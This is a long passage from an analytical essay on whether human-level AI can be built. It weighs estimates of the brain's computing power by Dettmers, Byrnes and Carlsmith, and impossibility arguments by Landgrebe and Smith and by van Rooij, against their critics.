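But the discovery of distant galaxies did not move Mars any further away, so it should discourage only someone who wants to reach the edge of the universe. Human intelligence is also a fixed target, since people could reason just as well before anyone had seen a synapse. A newly discovered detail of the brain makes intelligence harder to build only if intelligence depends on that detail. Loeb did not claim to know how many details it depends on, and he allowed that research might eventually produce something resembling human intelligence.

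AI Impacts complained that Allen and Greaves offered no measures of progress, but the same is true of everyone in this exchange. It asked for comparable measures of what brain science and AI have achieved and how fast each is moving, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen and Greaves about the pace. Such measures exist for instruments (the cost of mapping a neuron's connections, for example, has fallen more than a hundredfold), but they are much harder to devise for understanding. A researcher could count how many brain functions engineers have reproduced from a biological explanation, or check whether each new explanation takes more pages than the last, but neither Kurzweil nor his critics did anything like this.

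### What Thompson's circuit did

The complexity brake would be more worrying if evolution tends to produce designs that are hard to explain even when they are small. Thompson's evolved circuit, which Byrnes used to illustrate his concession to the pessimists, is the best-known evidence that evolution can produce such designs.

Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, described the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used a chip whose small logic cells an engineer can rewire by loading a string of bits, and he evolved a circuit in a 10-by-10 corner of those cells. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, which were signals that switched on and off either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second. Its output had to settle at a high voltage for one tone and a low voltage for the other.

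The first generation consisted of fifty random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played the tones and scored how well the output separated them. The better strings were more likely to become parents of the next generation, whose strings combined the parents' bits with a few random changes. After a few thousand generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

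An engineer would normally do this with a clock, a steady pulse that lets a circuit count how long each cycle of the input lasts. Thompson's circuit had no clock. Its cells respond within a few nanoseconds, yet a few dozen of them somehow had to keep track of the slower tone's cycle, which lasts a million nanoseconds.

When Thompson fixed cells at a constant value one by one, he found that most of the hundred made no difference. The 37 that mattered included a few that had no wired path to the output and so, judging by the wiring diagram, should not have affected it. They may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also did worse when Thompson moved it to a different corner of the same chip, and it worked reliably only over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius, roughly the range in which it had evolved.

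Human designers suppress such effects so they can reason about one part at a time, but selection keeps any change that raises the score, including one that works only because two wires happen to run close together. Animal evolution has had hundreds of millions of years and far more components, so a researcher who mapped only a brain's wiring could miss many such effects.

Thompson's later work weakens that conclusion in two ways. In 1999 he and Paul Layzell published an analysis that used probes, simulations and experiments to explain a good part of the circuit's behaviour, although they could not say how one section seemed to register the length of a pulse during which it had been inactive. They also evolved new circuits on several chips at once, under different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on a quirk of one chip would no longer be selected, and the process produced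 a tone detector that worked on all of them. Animal brains also have to work under varied conditions, so their evolution probably resembled the later experiment more than the first.

An engineer who wanted to tell the tones apart would not need to understand even the original circuit, since a clock and a counter can do the same job. Failing to understand such a circuit would be a real obstacle only to a builder who did not know what it was for.

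### Dettmers's estimate of the computing cost

Even if researchers understood the brain well enough to write a correct program, it could still be too slow to use, because each neuron might do an enormous amount of computation. Researchers usually estimate the computing power needed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second.

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making AI models run on cheaper hardware, made this argument in *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (2015). He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10²¹ FLOP/s or more and concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century.

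Dettmers thought earlier estimates were too low because they treated a neuron as a simple adding device. A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, which are branching fibres that carry thousands of synapses. The simple model treats dendrites as passive cables that carry charge to the cell body, and the neuron fires when enough arrives. But a dendrite can also produce its own electrical spike, which opens channels in neighbouring branches and amplifies the signals there, sometimes enough to make the whole cell fire. Work published in 2013 had shown that dendritic spikes help neurons in the visual system respond selectively to what an animal sees. Dettmers concluded that one neuron resembles a whole convolutional network (ConvNet).

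His total is the product of six numbers.

| What Dettmers counted | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 86 billion |
| Time steps per second | 200 |
| Synapses on each neuron | 10,000 |
| Recent states of each synapse that still matter | 5 |
| Branches on each neuron (50 dendrites with 5 branches each) | 250 |
| Recent states of each branch that still matter | 5 |

(8.6 × 10¹⁰) × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) = 1.075 × 10²¹

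Some of these values are too high even by his own account. Ten thousand synapses on each of 86 billion neurons makes 860 trillion, but elsewhere in the essay he says the adult brain has about 10 trillion. That figure is probably too low, but using the more common count of about 2,000 synapses per neuron would still cut the estimate to a fifth. He also writes that the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells have only about 4 dendrites and 15 inputs each, yet in the formula each one has 50 dendrites and 10,000 synapses. Correcting the values for these cells alone would cut the total by more than half.

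The figure of 200 steps per second is more defensible. It means that a simulation updates every five milliseconds, which Byrnes, who wrote a reply to the essay, accepts as roughly the right interval. But Dettmers describes it as neurons' average firing rate, and for that it is far too high, since neurons in the cortex average closer to one spike a second.

Dettmers considers his total a lower bound because it leaves out so much. It doesn't count learning, since nobody knows how the brain learns. It also leaves out signals that travel backwards into the dendrites, the chemistry inside each synapse, changes in which genes are active, and glia (brain cells other than neurons).

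### Simulating the biology or running the algorithm

Byrnes mainly objects to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. The formula counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, including synapses on the far side of the cell, then multiplies by 25 to cover every pairing of their recent states. Byrnes thinks this can't be right, because a distant branch responds to the combined effect of many synapses rather than to each one individually. A program could therefore calculate each synapse once, add up the effects on each branch and pass on the totals. The program also wouldn't need five old states if it kept a running record and updated it at every step.

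One neuron, with Dettmers's own numbers, is enough to show how much depends on this.

| How the program treats dendrites | Operations per neuron per step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse paired with every branch | 50,000 × 1,250 = 62,500,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Synapses and branches calculated separately, then combined | 50,000 + 1,250 = 51,250 | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| No dendrites at all | 50,000 | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ |
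| Separate calculation, with a running record in place of old states | 10,000 + 250 = 10,250 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

Dettmers's figure would be 1,250 times smaller without the dendrites, but in a program that calculates synapses and branches separately, the dendrites account for about 2 per cent of the total. So someone can accept everything Dettmers reports about dendritic spikes and still arrive at a total more than a thousand times smaller than his.

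Dettmers multiplied because he modelled the spread of charge through a neuron as a convolution, an operation that applies a filter at every position of its input. The computation needed for a straightforward convolution is the size of the input times the size of the filter. He notes in the same essay that brain simulations usually handle this physics with a step-by-step method that needs much less computation. He preferred convolution because programmers have good ways of training it, so that a model could form something like memories. That may be a sensible engineering reason, but it cannot show that the brain has to do that much computation.

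Byrnes adds that most synapses are silent at any given moment, which lowers the estimate by roughly another factor of ten. Altogether he thinks Dettmers's figure is about 50,000 times too high for the calculation it describes. He asks readers not to treat the figure divided by 50,000 as his own estimate of how much computation a brain needs, since he was only criticising Dettmers's figure.

He also objects more broadly that Dettmers estimated the computation needed to simulate the biology, while a builder needs only to run the algorithm that the biology carries out. For example, the timer that reproduces the lobster's rhythm needs almost none of the arithmetic needed to simulate the cells.

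Dettmers had considered this reply and called it arrogant, because people do not know how the brain learns and so have no basis for claiming that they can do the same job with less. He also argued that the brain needs a great deal of energy. Human ancestors could not have supported so many neurons without cooking, so natural selection should have removed any waste.

That is good evidence that brains use food efficiently, but weak evidence of how much arithmetic a computer needs to imitate them. Charge spreads along a dendrite by itself, using almost none of the animal's energy, but a computer may need thousands of operations to calculate where it went. Conversely, a chip multiplies two ten-digit numbers in about a nanosecond, while a person with a pencil needs several minutes. This doesn't make the chip more intelligent. How hard it is for one machine to imitate another depends on how different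 they are, as well as on how much useful work each does.

Dettmers was more persuasive in answering the common argument among AI researchers that planes fly without copying the details of birds. He agreed that builders need not replicate everything, but asked which details they could leave out, and Byrnes cannot answer that for most of the brain. Byrnes says it is an open question how much computing a brain-like program would need. He notes that the most brain-like programs for recognising images have needed a lot of computing. One by the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly took about 24 hours on 512 linked processors to learn from roughly a thousand clips of eight frames each. The engineering effort that ordinary networks have received might or might not make such programs much more efficient.

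### Imitating a single neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) gave the argument about dendrites its best experimental support in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. They used a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex, a large pyramidal cell with long, branching dendrites. They sent random patterns of input to its synapses and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial networks with different numbers of layers to predict the firing from the inputs, to within a millisecond. Good predictions required five to eight layers.

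They also traced this to one kind of receptor in the synapses, called NMDA, which passes more current when the membrane around it is already active and so helps to produce dendritic spikes. When they removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate the cell.

The study is strong evidence that a large cortical neuron can do much more than the single artificial-network unit that textbooks often compare it to. Estimating the brain's power by counting each neuron as one such unit therefore gives a number that is too small.

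A human-level program may not need a deep network for every neuron. The networks imitated a cell to the millisecond, and nobody knows whether thought depends on such precise timing. The test used random inputs, which may exercise abilities that the cell seldom uses in a living animal. And most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells that look nothing like this one.

A deep network may also be a poor tool for imitating a neuron. A real neuron's membrane and chemistry keep traces of recent input, so in *The ELM Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues designed a model with a few slowly fading memories. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier networks had needed millions. If a program uses each number once every millisecond, simulating 86 billion neurons takes almost 10²⁰ operations a second with a million numbers per neuron, and less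 than 10¹⁸ with 10,000. The computation fell at least a hundredfold because researchers found a more suitable description of the same cell.

### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He used four methods to estimate how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software.

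The mechanistic method adds up what the brain's parts do. Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, to cover both the synapse and whether the neuron fires, and arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Dettmers's total is much larger mainly because he counted operations for every synapse at every time step, whether or not a signal arrived, and then multiplied by the number of branches.

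The functional method starts from a machine that does the same job as some part of the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1998. He judged that a program would need about a billion operations a second to match the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's nerve tissue, so he estimated that matching the brain would take roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. This method avoids arguments about dendrites, but it assumes that a gram of cortex does as much computation as a gram of retina, and that the program does everything the retina does.

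Carlsmith derived an upper limit from physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A reader of Dettmers's essay made a similar calculation and said the real figure is probably several orders of magnitude lower, because no known machine comes close to perfect efficiency. If each arithmetic operation corresponds to at least one erased bit, Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ operations a second would put the brain within a factor of ten of the physical limit. This limit applies only to the brain's own computation, not to the number of operations an inefficient simulation of it might take.

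The communication method, which Carlsmith treated as the least developed, compares how much information brains and computers can move between their parts. Brains may be much better at moving information than the number of operations they perform suggests.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the probability that it takes more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. The range is very wide, and the four methods share some assumptions about which biological processes matter, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be. Even so, these estimates are hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that the brain needs at least 10²¹.

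### The estimates against the computers of 2026

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI since 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. On paper, one H100 matches Carlsmith's central figure. Newer chips are more than twice as fast, and the largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, enough to run something like half a million of these newer chips. Together, the chips would have a peak speed of roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is about equal to Dettmers's supposedly unreachable figure.

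Peak arithmetic speed overstates what these chips can do, however, because memory also limits them. Storing one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses takes 170 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the synapses alone would fill more than 2,000 chips. Each chip can read only about 3.4 terabytes a second from its memory, so a program that had to read every byte 200 times a second would need about 10,000 chips, which is well within the size of a large cluster.

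Dettmers anticipated the difference between peak and practical speed, so he used a benchmark that tests how well a supercomputer moves data as well as how fast it calculates. The best machine of 2013 managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on it, and reaching 10²¹ would take 21 doublings. He estimated that this would happen in 2037 if speed doubled about once a year, in 2053 if it doubled every 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it doubled every three years, which he thought most realistic.

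Dettmers's caution was justified on that benchmark. The leading machine in 2025, El Capitan in California, reached about 17 × 10¹⁵, a doubling every two and a half years. But the benchmark represents scientific simulations that need high numerical precision. Dettmers expected large machines to do even worse at training neural networks, because their chips would spend too long waiting for data from one another. They did better, because engineers found ways to divide the work. Meta reported that in 2024 it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips at around 40 per cent of their peak speed.

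Carlsmith assumed for his figure that the right software already existed, though he thought it might be very hard to create. Hardware of this size therefore removes one reason to think the project impossible in practice, but it does not supply the software or weaken Allen and Greaves's argument.

### Dettmers's case in 2025

By 2021, even as computing clusters grew, Dettmers had said that he stood by the essay and believed human-level AI was physically impossible on classical computers. He expected capability to grow at most about a hundredfold before engineers hit hard limits, including the speed of light and the difficulty of removing heat.

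Dettmers (2025) returned to the subject that December in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, asking readers to consider the physical reality of computation. The notes to a later debate, FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, list his main grounds as diminishing returns, the time and energy needed to move data to and from memory, and the claim that GPUs, the chips that train AI, will not improve meaningfully. He argued that the performance these chips deliver for their price peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off measures such as using fewer bits for each number, which can't be halved indefinitely. He thought only a year or two of useful scaling remained.

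The concern with memory and physical limits goes back to 2015. In his essay that year, he argued that computers could not match the brain, relying mainly on an estimate of what a brain computes (10²¹). He did not use that estimate in the debate. By 2025 he was arguing instead that computers, and the returns from making them larger, were about to stop improving. Disproving the 10²¹ figure would not refute this newer argument.

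Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud-computing company Together AI, replied the same month. He argued, according to Together AI's summary in *Research POV* (2025), that developers use current chips so inefficiently that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain. His employer sells that kind of expertise, but the figure for Llama 3 supports him, since more than half of the chips' peak speed went unused. Still, a single tenfold gain would delay Dettmers's limit without removing it. A reader of Dettmers's essay objected that it left out analogue chips, which can store a number and calculate with it in the same place and so avoid much of the traffic to memory.

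The past decade gives Dettmers some support on chips. A 2017 GPU performed about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a 2025 GPU performs nearly 20 times as many. The largest clusters grew from around ten thousand chips in 2020 to hundreds of thousands, so much of the growth in computing power came from buying more chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Physics allows an efficient human-level machine, since every human brain is one. Dettmers's limits apply to today's chips and the methods that run on them. How much those limits matter depends on how much arithmetic the brain's algorithm needs, which nobody will know until someone finds the algorithm.

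## The case that a human-level mind cannot be modelled or learned

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, however fast computers become. They also think it is impossible to build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, and Smith is a philosopher known for his work on organising scientific data.

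They accept that brains obey the known laws of physics, and they don't appeal to a soul, but they think nobody can use those laws to predict what a system as complicated as a brain will do. They mainly use "impossible" as mathematicians do when they say that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop.

### The argument from complex systems

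Their argument has five premises:

1. Human-level AI requires technology at least as intelligent as a person.
2. Engineers can create such technology only by writing software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system at work.
3. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
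5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

If all five claims are true, human-level AI is impossible. The claim that emulation is the only way matters most to anyone who hopes to build it from operating principles. To judge that claim, readers need to know what Landgrebe and Smith mean by a complex system. In his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven properties they use.

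| Property | What it means | For example, in a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Change and evolutionary character | Parts come and go, boundaries shift, and new kinds of part or interaction can appear | Synapses form and disappear |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and a part's role can change | Some neurons excite their neighbours and others inhibit them |
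| Force overlay | Several of the basic forces of physics act together | Electrical forces move charged atoms while gravity pulls on the tissue |
| Non-ergodic phase space | Averages over all the states a system could be in do not predict the path it takes | One frightening event can change a person's behaviour for life |
| Drivenness | A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | Blood delivers sugar and oxygen |
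| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing | Caffeine from a cup of coffee becomes part of the chemistry |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones | One extra spike might alter the timing of many later ones |

By contrast, an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit from little more than masses, positions and velocities, and the planets do not change in kind as they move.

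Some of these properties seem to have little to do with intelligence. Brains work almost entirely through electromagnetism, so it's hard to see why the presence of other forces should matter. Simon also doubts that the brain has all seven. Neuroscientists disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is, and some think it stays near a boundary between orderly and chaotic activity.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, found a problem with the definition. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough to make reliable predictions for technology. If that is the definition, the fourth premise is automatically true, but Landgrebe and Smith then have to show that the brain is complex in this sense,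 and it isn't enough to point out that it has many interacting parts.

### A chaotic system in one line

A very simple system is enough to show why chaos makes prediction hard. Ecologists sometimes use an equation of the following form as a toy model of an animal population, where *x* is a number between 0 and 1:

*x* (next) = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Suppose the true starting value is 0.3, but a researcher measures it as 0.300001.

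| Step | True value | Researcher's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The prediction is good for ten steps and useless after twenty. The reason is easier to see if *x* is written as sin²*θ*. The rule then turns sin²*θ* into 4 sin²*θ*(1 − sin²*θ*), which equals sin²(2*θ*), so each step doubles the angle *θ* and any error in it. After 20 steps the error is about a million (2²⁰) times as large. A researcher who measured the starting value a million times more precisely would gain only 20 more steps.

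Landgrebe and Smith expect the same of any approximate model of a complex system, writing that its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". They also think a brain is much harder to predict than this equation. The researcher in the example knows the exact rule, and the rule never changes, whereas a brain rewires itself as it runs. The researcher can also use averages. From almost any starting value, the sequence spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1 and half its time above 0.5. In a non-ergodic system, such averages would not describe how any single specimen behaves. Landgrebe and Smith note that nobody can compute the flow of a turbulent fluid exactly, and they regard turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems.

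Simon agrees that exact solutions are usually out of reach, as they already are for three bodies that attract one another by gravity. But approximations were accurate enough for NASA to crash its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and to bring back a sample from another with OSIRIS-REx. The solar system lacks most of the seven properties, so these missions don't prove that anyone could do as well with a brain, but they do show that a model has to be judged against a purpose. By Simon's account, Landgrebe and Smith themselves ask for predictions that are accurate enough for the task at hand.

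### Predicting one brain and building another

The two columns of the table are completely different by step 20, but both follow the same rule and both are good examples of a chaotic sequence. Someone who wanted another such sequence, without needing to match the original, could start from almost any number.

Simon illustrates this distinction with hurricanes. Perhaps nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can still build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. In the same way, a machine might have human-level intelligence without copying any actual person. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that complex systems cannot be predicted, it follows only that nobody can reproduce one particular brain in every respect.

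Whole brain emulation is therefore more vulnerable to their argument than building from operating principles is, because a builder who wants a new mind has no original to match. A person who wants to survive as software, however, presumably wants the software to go on behaving as he would have. Even here Simon sees no simple refutation, because people change a great deal during their lives without becoming someone else.

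Landgrebe and Smith do sometimes ask for knowledge of individuals. They write that to explain how a brain produces consciousness, researchers would have to understand what every cell contributes, in individual people as well as in people in general. Rapaport replies that AI researchers are not trying to do this. Human abilities cover a range, and a machine needs only to fall somewhere within it.

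Rapaport also questions the claim that emulation is the only way to build human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith treat "brain", "neurocognitive system" and "intelligence" as if they were the same thing, but AI researchers are still trying to find out whether something other than a brain can be intelligent. Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. One program simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also uses the same method. For example, two programs can sort a list of names by different methods and give the same result, and a user who only wants the sorted list has no reason to care which program she has.

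Someone who followed Byrnes would aim for something between these. She would use the brain's learning procedure, which is part of its method, and leave out most of the cells' behaviour. She would not need a model that predicts what a brain will do, just as an engineer who writes the learning rule for the digit-recognising network does not have to predict its trained weights. Rapaport similarly points out that engineers build steam engines and computers although nobody has an exact mathematical account of all the physical forces inside them.

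Landgrebe and Smith say they have considered other strategies and rejected them. Their strongest argument is that every computer program is a mathematical model, which takes an input and computes an output. If no such model can deal with the complexity of human life, a learned program will fail just as a copied one would. This argument is serious, but it is more about the world a machine would have to live in than about the brain it imitates.

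Simon considers another defence that Landgrebe and Smith could offer, which is that the brain's complexity may contribute to its intelligence, so any machine with comparable abilities must also have the seven properties. He sees no clear reason why a machine couldn't have them. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, produces patterns that grow, move and interact unpredictably. A neural network in training keeps changing its weights, can get stuck in one region of possible settings, and can end up with very different settings after a tiny change. To show that a machine could have drivenness and force overlay, Simon has to count simulated energy and forces, which Landgrebe and Smith might reject. But they would then need to explain why thinking depends on real energy flows and not on patterns that a program can reproduce.

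### New mathematics and the demand for perfection

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith show at most that people cannot model complex systems with the mathematics they have now. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem rules out any future solution, because it assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof, and argue only that each known kind of mathematical model fails.

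They answered this objection in advance. They wrote that the new mathematics required would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had concluded it would never come. They also compared human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, which nobody expects new physics to make possible.

The comparison with a perpetual motion machine gives Landgrebe and Smith little support, because such a machine would violate a well-tested law about energy, and they name no equally well-tested law that a human-level program would violate. Their pessimism about new mathematics may be reasonable as a forecast, since they know of no promising proposals, but it isn't a proof. Rapaport adds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He also cites the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe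 and Smith say they rely on most. In its opening pages, Stefan Thurner and his colleagues promise to show that people who call complex systems incomprehensible are wrong.

Rapaport also complains that they ask for too much. They say that when a machine replaces people in complex tasks, "inexact predictions are insufficient", and that a self-driving car needs the reliability of mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable. People act on partial models of the world, and Rapaport thinks they have to, because someone who tried to take account of everything would never do anything. Intelligence may therefore require ignoring most of the detail.

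Simon puts the same objection as a dilemma. Landgrebe and Smith argue, mainly in an earlier paper, that human-level intelligence means coping with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market. Simon replies that if people cope with hurricanes, they do so with imperfect models, the best of which run on computers. If people don't cope with them, a machine can have human-level intelligence without doing so either.

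Landgrebe and Smith's argument has so far been tested in practice only on language. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately to any conversation taken as a whole. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the first edition. Rapaport thinks that such programs don't understand what they produce, but he allows that they arguably do give the kind of responses Landgrebe and Smith ruled out. Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that fluent conversation falls short of intelligence, but they were too confident about what engineers could achieve with imperfect models.

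### A theorem about learning from examples

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, offers a proof with Guest and other colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and even that it may be fast and efficient. But they argue that finding a program that behaves like a person is so hard that nobody will manage it in practice.

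They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains a program on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. Both are strings of ones and zeros, and *n* is the length of *s*. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*, which represents how people behave.

Dr. Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, and she can draw as many examples as she has time for. She may use any method of machine learning, including those not yet invented. Her program can be no longer than a limit *K*, which represents the memory available to her, but she knows that a suitable program exists.

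The standard for success is also very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the smaller set that people might display in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia must find a program *A* such that, for a randomly drawn situation,

Pr[ *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the chance that a random guess would look human, and *ε*(*n*) is the small margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations take more bits to describe, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, if the only behaviours are "yes" and "no", people always give the same answer in a given situation, and a situation takes 100 bits to describe, then a margin of 1/*n*² means the program has to be right 50.01 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success is not negligible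 in the same sense.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they prove that it is intractable.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each made up of a string of *n* bits and one further bit. The source is guaranteed to be one of two kinds. Either a short, fast program can predict the further bit from the string every time, or no program of that length can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which kind it is.

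Telling the two cases apart can be hard, even though they are very different. For example, a message in a secret code looks like noise to anyone without the key, although someone who has it can read the message perfectly. To establish that a key exists, a codebreaker may have to search an enormous number of possible keys. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

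Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They show that she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. She feeds the method pairs from the source, treating each string as a situation and the further bit as the behaviour.
2. The method returns a program, which she tests on fresh pairs.
3. She repeats this many times and keeps the program that did best.
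4. If that program clearly beats chance, she answers that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise she answers that none does.

All of these steps are fast if the learning method is fast. She would then have a fast solution to a problem that has none, so the method cannot exist.

Here, a method is "fast", or tractable, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. For *n* = 100, that is a million steps. If the time grows like 2ⁿ instead, the same problem takes about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 40 million years. Adding 1 to *n* doubles the time. The formal result is that AI-by-Learning is "NP-hard", which means that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found one. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method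 exists, though nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", one that looks human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They extend the argument to building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could make and assemble all the parts quickly, they would have a fast way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out.

A result of this kind describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger. It doesn't give the difficulty at any particular size, so it cannot by itself show that human situations are large enough to be intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail even the low standard they set. That is hard to reconcile with language models, which predict the next word of unfamiliar human writing far better than chance.

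### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the theorem is about the wrong problem. His objection concerns the distribution *D*.

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as a representation of human behaviour, but their proof also requires Dr. Ingenia's method to work on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have no special connection to people. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those pairs. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method learns from every possible source of data. Computer scientists have known for decades that some simple functions are unlearnable in this way.

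To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to other tasks. The mathematics doesn't depend on *D* being about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for photographs" would prove that computers can't learn to recognise images, which they learned to do in 2012. The same argument would "prove" that no program can learn to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey, which is trivially easy.

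Real behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly follow grammar when they write. Van Rooij and colleagues restrict *D* only by requiring that a reasonably fast process be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows any amount of gibberish that no human would produce.

He compares the mistake to that of a student who assumes a particular logic puzzle is hard because puzzles of its general kind are hard. Deciding whether a long list of conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, but if each condition mentions only two items, a computer can solve even a very long list quickly. Someone who wants to show that a particular puzzle is hard therefore has to examine that puzzle.

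Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains the hard cases, since people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, including the scrambling procedures used in cryptography. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. The procedure becomes much easier to learn if the data include what people write down along the way, and the task becomes unnatural if they don't. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and a machine isn't expected to do so to count as intelligent. People may also carry out only procedures they have learned from somewhere, in which case the data could include the instructions too.

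Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim that van Rooij and colleagues have proved human-level AI intractable. It also undercuts their description of the result as a lower limit on the real difficulty. They made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data, but they made it harder by requiring a method that works on any data. The theorem still holds for arbitrary data, and Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved whether human behaviour is learnable.

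### Builders who know how brains learn

Whether or not the proof is sound, Dr. Ingenia knows less than someone who understands the brain's operating principles. She has only examples of behaviour to work from. Someone who understands the principles also knows something about the learner that produced the behaviour, including its inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learned to recognise photographs partly because their layout suits natural images, and Guerzhoy argues that any proof of intractability would probably have to deal with biases of this kind.

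Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, summarised a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem. According to the summary, learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Brain science could supply such assumptions. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 bits long, far too many to try. Suppose instead that researchers had worked out the brain's learning procedure except for ten settings, each with four possible values. That would leave 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million. Testing them all would be slow and expensive, since each test might mean training a whole system, but the number of tests would no longer be astronomical.

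Van Rooij and colleagues would probably answer that this moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, because someone still has to discover the principles. They say that no routine procedure can create or explain minds, and that cognitive science has to progress slowly. They may be right about the pace. But the theorem concerns learning from samples of behaviour. Neuroscientists can also look inside the brain, trace its connections and interfere with its parts, which should make the principles easier to discover than they would be from behaviour alone.

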